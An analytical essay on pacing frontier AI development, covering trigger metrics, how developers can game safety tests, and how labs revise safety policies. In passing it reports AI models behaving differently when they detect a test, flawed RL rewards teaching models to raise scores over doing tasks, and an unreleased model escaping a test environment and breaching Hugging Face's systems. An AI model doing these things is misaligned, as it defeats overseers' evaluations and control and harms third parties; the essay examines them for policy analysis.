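According to the AI Futures Project's model, the 14-day delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its other research, so most of what drives progress did not stop. The effect would be considerably larger, according to the same model, if Anthropic kept up the practice, because the delay would then affect successive AI models.

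Those two or three days measure only when capabilities arrive. The delay may also have given Anthropic six weeks to improve its security before it had a more capable model to protect, which the forecast doesn't include. Still, six weeks is less than a fifth of the eight months in the first example.

It is possible to work out how much such a delay would have to achieve. A developer pays for an unconditional measure whether or not the danger is real, and the measure prevents only a share of the harm, e. It is worth its cost C if

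p × e × C_M > C.

If there is a 10% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion, so a delay that costs $1 billion has to prevent at least a tenth of that harm to be worthwhile. A delay of two or three days would be very unlikely to do that by itself, so the case for it depends on what Anthropic does with the time.

### The case against acting without a trigger

People who doubt the danger can accept if-then commitments because the restrictions apply only if a specified condition is met. An unconditional restraint such as a compute cap applies from the first day, and the doubters may be right. If only 1% of models were dangerous, and missing a dangerous model did ten times as much harm as restricting a safe one, restricting every model would do about ten times as much harm as restricting none.

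Needless delay deprives people of whatever they would have gained from better models. Amodei argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he also mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, a year of needless delay would leave many families in that position, and nobody could identify which ones.

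Restraint may also be hard to reverse. wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be difficult to restart, so a pause would probably turn into a long slump. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks it would be a blunder to halt and later resume in a worse position. He is more open to slowing down, but complains that nobody has defined what that would involve and warns that hurried policymakers may adopt a badly designed version.

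Some also fear that a rival country will catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this matters more than a few months' lead in research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. Both replies are reasonable for a short slowdown but weaker for the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires. He accepts that a delay that long would probably need an international agreement.

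Supporters of acting now have a good argument against waiting for a trigger. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may be weaker than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Companies and governments would also have to coordinate at the last minute, and thieves can steal a company's research methods before it has built anything dangerous. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) pictures the same drive in thick fog and thinks that Anthropic has in effect slowed from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

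Westover concedes that a slowdown could last too long, delaying AI's benefits and letting an adversary get ahead. But the braking analogy is strongest for measures such as logging, monitoring and early security work. These cost little compared with a disaster, so C_F is small and even a 1% chance of danger can justify them. A compute cap costs much more, so justifying one requires correspondingly better evidence.

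Governments can also prepare for a slowdown without ordering one. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, so that society has the option to buy time. Such tools shorten s in the formula. If governments and companies had already agreed on how to verify a compute cap, they could impose it within weeks of a warning and set the trigger much closer to the danger.

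If a government does impose a cap without a trigger, it should set an end date, because no test result will end the cap automatically. Larsen and Dean want their year of delay used to build a more durable system. A cap that lapsed after that year unless regulators renewed it would limit the harm from a mistake and might reassure investors who would otherwise expect it to become permanent.

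## Guarding a trigger against gaming by developers

The calculations of lead time and error costs assume that the developer hasn't gamed the score. But a developer whose launch depends on the score has a reason to game it, and usually knows the test at least as well as the regulator does. In the earlier example, the test was not worth running if it caught fewer than 28% of dangerous models. A developer could push a real test's detection rate below that level without lying.

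### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with a basketball coach who picks players by height, though such a coach can encounter all four.

- *Regressional*: The measure tracks the goal only loosely. Tall candidates tend to play better, but the tallest is rarely the best.
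- *Extremal*: The relationship breaks down at extreme values. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: Changing the measure leaves the goal unchanged. If the coach buys the team thick-soled shoes, the players get taller but no better.
- *Adversarial*: Somebody else manipulates the measure. Candidates who hear about the coach's rule put lifts in their shoes.

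Regressional errors are the easiest to correct. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of a good score's margin above the mean is luck, so a model that scores four points safer than average is about two points safer. A regulator who knows how noisy the test is can make that correction. But if the test occasionally makes enormous errors, most of the best scores come from those errors, and a model with a good score may be safer than one with an extremely good score.

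The heart drugs were a case of the causal form, because suppressing the extra beats did not protect the patients. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. Informative answers tend to be long, so a system that grades answers may learn to give longer ones higher grades, and a model trained on those grades will write longer answers that are no better. A limit on pretraining loss risks the extremal form, because nobody has observed how loss relates to ability below the lowest loss recorded so far.

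A regulator can make any of these mistakes even if everyone is honest. Gaming requires someone with a motive to mislead, and that motive grows with the stakes. A test that worked well in research may therefore fail once a launch depends on it.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

US regulators approve a new car partly by running it on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule lets regulators compare cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, at up to 40 times the standard.

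The discovery began in late 2012, when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to know how much European-designed diesel cars sold in the US emitted on real roads. It asked engineers at West Virginia University to test two cars with one kind of exhaust treatment and one car with another. The university received about $69,000 for the work, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

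The engineers fitted portable measuring equipment to the three cars and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, as ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, also took the laboratory test and passed. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the standard, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

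Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published these results in May. They had found a gap between two measurements, but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. It admitted to the software only after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. On 18 September 2015, the EPA and California announced the violations in four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 (CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) puts the number of cars at about 482,000, so the road study had cost about 14 cents per car. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties.

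The laboratory test accurately measured what came out of the exhaust pipe, so repeating it with better instruments would have produced the same passing result. The engineers exposed the cheating by measuring the cars in conditions that the software didn't recognise.

Fraud explained only part of the gap between laboratory and on-road results. ICCT (2015) distinguishes Volkswagen's illegal device from the legal loopholes that let manufacturers comply with the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose, and notes that official test results had improved without a similar improvement on the road. A regulator who only banned test-detecting software would have left those loopholes open. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, even if no developer intends it.

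### Why a bigger reward doesn't help

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how people divide their effort when an employer can measure only part of what they do. A similar small model shows what a regulator gains from audits.

Suppose a developer's safety score is a + g, where a is real safety and g is gaming. Each point is worth w to the developer, perhaps because a model that looks safer can launch sooner. Real safety costs c_a·a²/2 and gaming costs c_g·g²/2, so each extra unit of either costs more than the last. The developer's profit is

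w(a + g) − c_a·a²/2 − c_g·g²/2.

The developer adds real safety until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when c_a·a = w. It does the same with gaming, so a = w/c_a and g = w/c_g. The table starts with w = 2, c_a = 4 and c_g = 1, then changes one number at a time.

| Situation | Real safety | Gaming | Score | Share of score from gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming is cheap | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 80% |
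| Audits raise c_g to 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 33% |
| Reward doubles to w = 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Better methods cut c_a to 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |

The share of the score that comes from gaming is c_a/(c_a + c_g), which doesn't depend on w, so a larger reward, or a larger penalty for failing, increases real safety and gaming in the same proportion. Audits make the score a more accurate measure of real safety but, in this simple version, don't increase real safety. They also cut the score by 70%, so an official who judged the audits by the score would conclude that they had failed badly.

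In the model, safety work and gaming are separate activities. If the same engineers do both, gaming takes time away from safety work, and Holmström and Milgrom showed that a weaker reward can then be better than a strong one.

### Choosing which versions to report

The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that the site had let a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

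Equally good versions of a model get different scores by chance, and the best of 27 will typically score about two standard deviations above their average. A developer can also stay below a safety threshold by testing many versions and choosing one with a low score. Suppose the threshold is 50%, a model's true score is 54%, and chance typically moves a result by three points. A single test has about a 9% chance of coming out below 50%. If the developer tests 27 nearly identical versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores below 50% is about 92%. The developer can then release that version and truthfully report that it scored below the threshold.

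Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score and limit private testing, perhaps to three versions at a time. For a safety threshold, that limit alone would not be enough, because a developer with three versions would still have a 25% chance of at least one lucky pass. Averaging the three results would cut that chance to about 1%. But averaging only makes sense for versions that are practically the same, and a version that differs in an important way needs its own test.

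The large companies also received much more of the Arena's data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. On a danger test, a developer would want a low score, and could train a model to fail familiar questions without removing the underlying knowledge.

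Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Developers also have good reasons to test unfinished models privately. But picking the best of 27 scores still tends to overstate how good the chosen model is.

### Testing a model weakly

The easiest way for a developer to get a low danger score may be to put little effort into the test. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for agents with low and high elicitation, meaning how much work goes into their prompts, tools and supporting software. A developer could spend a week on the danger test with a basic prompt and two months on the benchmark it plans to advertise. It would not have to falsify anything, and an outsider could hardly tell afterwards whether it had meant to lower the score or had run short of time.

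Outside testers can't always make up the difference. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum discussion, one participant inferred that the UK government's testers had only shallow access to that model and so might miss abilities that users would later draw out. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

Developers can also elicit capabilities unevenly without intending to game a test. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan compared capability scores using the best internal settings for Claude models and public settings for OpenAI's. The comparison may therefore understate the capabilities of OpenAI's models. A sensible rule would require a developer to put at least as much effort into its danger tests as into the scores it advertises, and to disclose the hours and tools it used for both.

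### Making pretraining loss look worse

A limit on pretraining loss would forbid models that predict text too well. A developer would game it by making a good predictor look worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that this would do the developer almost no harm, because customers and staff don't use the loss figure. But to get a lower capability score, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the result. In the incentive model, c_g is close to zero for loss and much higher for a capability index.

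*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, one Z in the test text makes its loss infinite.

An auditor would notice that at once, but a milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.69, and its developer makes it assign 1% of the correct tokens a thousandth of the probability it otherwise would. The loss rises by 0.01 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.07, to 0.76. A model in the range where Pachocki expects important new abilities would then look no better than one that OpenAI has already released.

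Larsen et al. and Kaplan mention several other changes that could raise the measured loss with little or no damage to the finished model. The table adds a possible check for each.

| Change | Why the loss rises | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Divide text into larger tokens | Each token carries more information | Measure loss per character |
| Train for a different goal, such as filling in missing words | The model gets less practice at predicting the next token | Retrain a copy briefly on next-token prediction |
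| Skip the last small adjustments of pretraining | Those adjustments usually lower the loss | Finish them on a copy, then measure |
| Let the test text's format drift away from the training text's | Unfamiliar formatting is harder to predict | Fix the format in advance and try several |

Differences in tokenization distort comparisons of loss per token between developers, even when nobody is gaming them. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This lowers Anthropic's loss per token and would make its models look closer to a shared limit than they are.

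Larsen and colleagues would have auditors look for hidden ability by reading the training code and data, and perhaps by briefly retraining the model to bring the ability out. They concede that what counts as gaming may be unclear. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once simply because the method works better, but doing so would also change the model's loss figure.

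### Moving effort to a stage without a limit

A developer can also comply with a limit while making progress through methods the limit doesn't cover. If it covers only pretraining, the obvious alternative is reinforcement learning (RL), which gave o3 a far higher capability score than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Kaplan expects companies would start from smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply much more RL. They might even move some ordinary text prediction into the RL stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit.

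He thinks this could make models more dangerous. A mistake in the scoring can teach a model to raise its score instead of doing the task. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also published misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time. Lower scores are better, and they improved with the strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

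This is thin evidence, as he acknowledges. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. The comparison varies the strength of the pretrained model, not the amount of RL, so it doesn't show what happens when a company gives a small model much more RL.

OpenAI has found that as pretraining loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitors to improve along with the models. On balance, he considers it riskier to limit pretraining and leave RL free. More fundamentally, Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, in which case a limit on loss might not prevent the development it was meant to delay.

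Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit also lets unused progress build up, because developers can spend the time finding better training methods. Suppose a limit lasts a year, during which research would have cut the lowest achievable loss by 0.10. When the limit ends, a single three-month training run might achieve nearly all of that reduction. Regulators gain a year, but they then have three months to deal with changes that would otherwise have taken twelve. While the limit is in force, a thief could also take the new methods to a company that never accepted it.

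Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI has this drawback. For example, a company under a cap on research compute can switch its chips back to capability research when the cap ends. The build-up makes a limit harmful only if the later rush does more damage than the delay prevented, and regulators can soften the rush by lifting the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well. That would address the cause of the build-up, but auditors can measure a model's loss far more easily than they can tell what a company's researchers have learned.

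### Telling gaming from ordinary progress

Some models fall below a threshold even though their developers weren't trying to avoid it. OpenAI released o1 and o3 well before its chief scientist proposed a limit on loss, so it can't have turned to RL to avoid one. The EU's compute threshold has become less accurate for similar reasons. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on other methods, whose compute the rules often don't count.

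A regulator can rarely prove a motive, but timing offers some evidence. A method that companies adopted before the rule, or that companies the rule doesn't cover also use, is probably ordinary progress. If eight new models fall just below a compute threshold and none just above it, developers are probably adjusting to the threshold.

Many cases will fall between deliberate concealment and ordinary progress. Kaplan argues that a hard limit can distort a measure even if nobody sets out to cheat. When two training methods work equally well and only one keeps the model within the limit, a sensible manager will choose that one. It would be unfair to fine the company for this, and the regulator would do better to close the loophole for everyone. The regulator should penalize developers only for deliberate concealment, and should improve the metric when ordinary progress has made it less reliable.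 The safeguards should apply in all of these cases, because the developer's intent doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

### What the defences cost

One defence is to use several metrics at once, because a developer that can fake one may struggle to fake four. Issues in Science and Technology recommends keeping them separate, because a single combined score can hide a decline in one of its parts. However, using more metrics produces more false alarms if any one flag is enough to require safeguards. If each of four independent metrics has a 10% chance of flagging a harmless model, this rule will restrict 34% of harmless models. Requiring two flags cuts that to 5%, but the developer then has to fake only three metrics instead of four. The one-flag rule is probably better when missing a harmful model is far worse than a false alarm.

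Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train models on them. Test questions can also enter training data by accident, and OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had got into GPT-4's. A regulator could publish 800 questions and keep 200 secret. If a model then answered 70% of the public questions correctly but only 55% of equally hard secret ones, it would probably have memorised some of the public set, since chance would rarely produce so large a gap. On a test for dangerous capabilities, it would instead be suspicious if a model did worse on the public questions than on the secret ones.

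When evaluators keep test questions secret, outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the answers right. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of their methods. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, a set of hidden questions may also be good for only one use, because the developer can record each question as the testers ask it.

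The Volkswagen case supports measuring in a second way. A tester could buy an ordinary customer account, ask questions similar to those in the official test, and compare the answers with the official results. Such checks are still uncommon. NIST, the US standards agency, found that methods for monitoring AI systems after release remain underdeveloped, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The main drawback of these checks is delay. Volkswagen had sold hundreds of thousands of cars by the time road tests exposed it, and a regulator can't accept a similar delay if the danger is a biological weapon. For the worst risks, the second measurement has to come before release, for example through a hands-on trial with novices for any model that scores close to the threshold on cheaper tests.

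Evaluators who work inside a company can learn how many versions it tested, how long it spent on elicitation and which results it left out. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators, 机器之心 reports. Under terms announced in October 2026, Anthropic cannot veto reports by the METR staff it has admitted, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's terms, announced in November, let it redact confidential information and ask its evaluators to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if a trigger provides only a few months of lead time.

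In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a deep audit goes out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want its conclusions to lapse when the company changes something important.

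Inside access requires a company to show its secrets to people who may later work for a rival. It can also make evaluators reluctant to offend the company that lets them in or pays them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They would also standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. Many of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, but the precautions would restrict their own organisations too.

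Employees may know things that no evaluator thinks to ask about. Suppose ten people know that their company has gamed a test, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 40%. If legal protection for whistleblowers raises each person's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one report rises to 80%. California's SB 53 includes such protections.

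But managers can respond by telling fewer people. If only three people know, the chance falls back to 39%, and the company's own safety staff may be among those not told. Someone also has to investigate every report, including the mistaken ones. Protection does little about weak elicitation, because the people who rushed a test may not think they did anything wrong.

### When a gameable rule is better than none

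Larsen and colleagues list ways to game a limit on loss but still support one. They think a concrete number is harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe, that auditors would probably notice blatant cheating, and that companies could amend the standard as problems appeared. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, but Pachocki's proposal does not assign anyone that role. A weak standard could also replace a better one, though they expect the benefit of having any real standard to outweigh that risk. This is a guess about politics, and a company that has just accepted one limit may well resist the next.

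The incentive model partly supports them. Without a rule, w is zero and the developer does no safety work beyond what it would have done anyway. With a rule but no audits, the developer adds 0.5 units of real safety, although its score shows 2.5. The rule therefore leaves the public better off than no rule would, unless a government trusts the score and drops other protections worth more than 0.5 units. Until audits are in place, a regulator can require more safeguards because of a bad score but shouldn't remove any because of a good one.

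## Revising a trigger metric when the evidence changes

Any trigger metric will eventually need changing, because models become too capable for the test questions, better training methods make compute thresholds obsolete, and developers find ways around whatever a rule measures. A trigger will become outdated if nobody can revise it, but it won't constrain the developer if the developer can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

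Even unbiased evidence can lead to a biased threshold if only one side decides which revisions to make. Suppose a threshold is about right and the developer reviews it every year. Because the evidence is noisy, each review is equally likely to suggest raising it by 20% or lowering it by 20%. A developer that adopts the increases and postpones the cuts will typically have made two or three increases after five years, leaving the threshold 44% or 73% too high, even though evidence supported each increase. A regulator that adopted only the cuts would set the threshold too low and restrict many harmless models.

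### Planning the revisions in advance: the Thames Estuary

In *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001), Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave proposed handling this through *adaptive policymaking*. Planners start with a policy they can carry out now and list the assumptions that could make it fail if they prove wrong. They protect against some failures immediately. For the rest, they choose signposts to monitor, decide what value of each will prompt a response, and prepare that response in advance. The response may be a small correction or, if the main assumptions no longer hold, a complete reassessment.

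Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues added a map of possible sequences of actions in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Each action has a tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer achieves its goal, and the map shows which other actions are still available at that point. Planners can then see whether a cheap choice today would rule out an action they may need in thirty years.

The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100, which protects London from tidal floods. After a North Sea flood killed more than 300 people in England in 1953, the Thames Barrier took almost thirty years to come into operation. A replacement could take as long, so London can't wait for the barrier to fail before starting one. But nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, and a new barrier might prove unnecessary.

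The plan, which the government approved in 2012, assumed a sea-level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100 and included options for up to 2.7 metres. For the first few decades, the Environment Agency would maintain and improve the existing defences and protect the land that larger ones would need. It would decide later whether to upgrade the barrier or build a new one. Meanwhile it would track ten indicators, including sea level, river flow and the condition of the defences, with a full review every ten years and a lighter one in between.

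The deadline for deciding how to replace the flood defences depends on how fast the sea rises and how long construction takes. Suppose the existing defences can cope with another 40 centimetres of sea-level rise and a replacement takes 30 years to build. If the sea rises 4 millimetres a year, the defences will last 100 years and the decision can wait for 70. If it rises 8 millimetres a year, they will last 50 years and the decision can wait for only 20. Doubling the rate cuts the waiting time by more than two-thirds because the construction time stays the same.

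The first full review brought dates forward. The updated plan of 2023 calls for a decision on the barrier by 2040, about ten years earlier than in the original plan, and for higher river defences through London by 2050, fifteen years earlier. These changes did not require abandoning the plan, because it had always treated the dates as estimates.

Tracking several indicators also kept the planners from overreacting. In the winter of 2013–14 the agency closed the barrier 50 times, roughly the most that engineers consider sustainable in a year. Of these closures, 41 were meant to relieve river flooding after exceptional rain, so the high total did not reflect a sudden rise in sea level. Someone who counted only closures might have ordered a new barrier decades early.

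An AI developer can copy the plan's structure, but it makes more sense to tie reviews to releases, since dozens of models would come out in the ten years between the plan's reviews. A high reading could also stop a developer from launching a product, a commercial pressure the Environment Agency doesn't face when it reads its tide gauges.

### Relaxing a rule: recombinant DNA

The Thames planners moved their dates towards greater caution. US health officials had to decide when to become less cautious.

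In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might create a germ that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to voluntarily halt certain experiments. After a conference at Asilomar, California, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of this research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and required safeguards for the others, with four levels of laboratory containment and specially weakened bacteria for riskier work.

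The guidelines resembled if-then commitments, but their conditions were mostly guesses. For example, they required stricter containment for DNA from primates than for DNA from cold-blooded animals, on the theory that primate DNA was more likely to carry something that could infect people. Nobody had any cases of harm to check this theory against.

NIH then gathered evidence. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with foreign DNA inside it. Researchers also tested the risk directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into the bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The results, published in 1979, showed that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

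NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, had the authority to relax the rules. He took advice from a standing committee and held public hearings. The revision of December 1978 lowered many containment requirements and exempted some experiments. It also required more scrutiny of later relaxations. NIH had to publish each major proposal, allow at least 30 days for comments, discuss the proposal in an open committee meeting and find that it posed no significant risk. At the same time, the health department added committee members from fields such as law and public health. More exemptions followed, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special containment.

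NIH had a conflict of interest because it funded the research it was regulating. The historian Susan Wright has argued that pressure from scientists and the new biotechnology industry, as well as evidence, shaped the decision to relax the rules. Still, the decision has held up well. Laboratories have since done an enormous number of these experiments, mostly with few special precautions, and no known epidemic has come from them.

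Laboratories in 1982 used the same *E. coli* strain that researchers had tested in 1977, so the results still applied. A reassuring result about one AI model may not apply to a model released six months later, so a developer that relaxes a safeguard needs to repeat the test on later models.

### OpenAI's rewrite after Astra and Hugging Face

In August 2026, OpenAI had to revise its rules while it was applying them. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the highest cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. Around the same time, a different unreleased model escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

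OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved in the breach because it had underestimated the model's abilities, Constantin reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had focused on the work the company considered riskiest and had not covered every training run that used tools. Monitoring therefore depended on a forecast of each model's abilities, and it was missing when that forecast was too low.

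On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Most of the text dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), though OpenAI had already updated it once. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes that earlier update, which reduced four risk levels to two and strengthened the requirements for showing that safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

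OpenAI added safeguards before the new text was ready. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. For models at least as capable as one it calls Sol, it also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

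OpenAI kept using the old framework in the meantime, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It could have argued instead that a framework it was about to replace no longer applied.

It is less clear who inside the company can resist a weaker draft. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

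In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards for the industry based on two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards first would be a real limit if someone enforced it. But he has a point about the word "evolving", because unless the standards say who may change a limit and on what evidence, the companies will be able to move it when they reach it.

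### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic promised that if a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 is the set of protections Anthropic switched on in May 2025.

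Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the measures that safety would require across the industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If safeguards fall short, the company "would strongly consider pausing", but the policy requires it to delay only in certain circumstances.

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
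| Required safeguards aren't ready | Use equally strong temporary measures. If that fails, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of comparable models. | Delay if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all close rivals can make a strong case that their own models are safe. Otherwise, no duty to delay. |
| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its requirements, but must admit the overall risk and urge the US government to act. | Anthropic may proceed, but must explain why. The board and an outside trust must approve if the rival's risk is a major part of the argument. |
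| Protecting the most capable models from theft by governments | Required | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Regular public account of risk | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

Neither of the two circumstances that require a delay covers a close race in which some rivals have weak safeguards. Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to prepare for, so the new promise to delay may not apply when a delay would matter most.

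Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. GovAI describes how the exceptions to it became broader over time. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In the third, Anthropic no longer needs an exception because it has not promised to match the industry recommendations.

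Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that better models had appeared by the time they finished. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, so crossing a threshold was unlikely to prompt wider action. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. RAND had described its highest security level as "currently not possible".

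GovAI argues that if declaring a threshold crossed would force a company into an extremely expensive pause, its staff have a reason not to declare it, and its published risk assessments may become misleading.

These problems are serious, but none of them is evidence that the models are less dangerous than Anthropic had believed. NIH relaxed its rules because the danger looked smaller, whereas Anthropic did so because the tests were unclear and the safeguards were too expensive to adopt alone. Anthropic could have handled the unclear tests more cautiously, as it did in 2025 when it treated an ambiguous result as crossing the threshold.

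The rewrite's defenders have a good reply. GovAI reacted badly at first but concluded that Anthropic was better off being honest about its constraints than keeping a commitment it wouldn't follow. Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections, and it discloses more in its risk reports than in its earlier publications. GovAI still thinks the company could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models. It also worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency.

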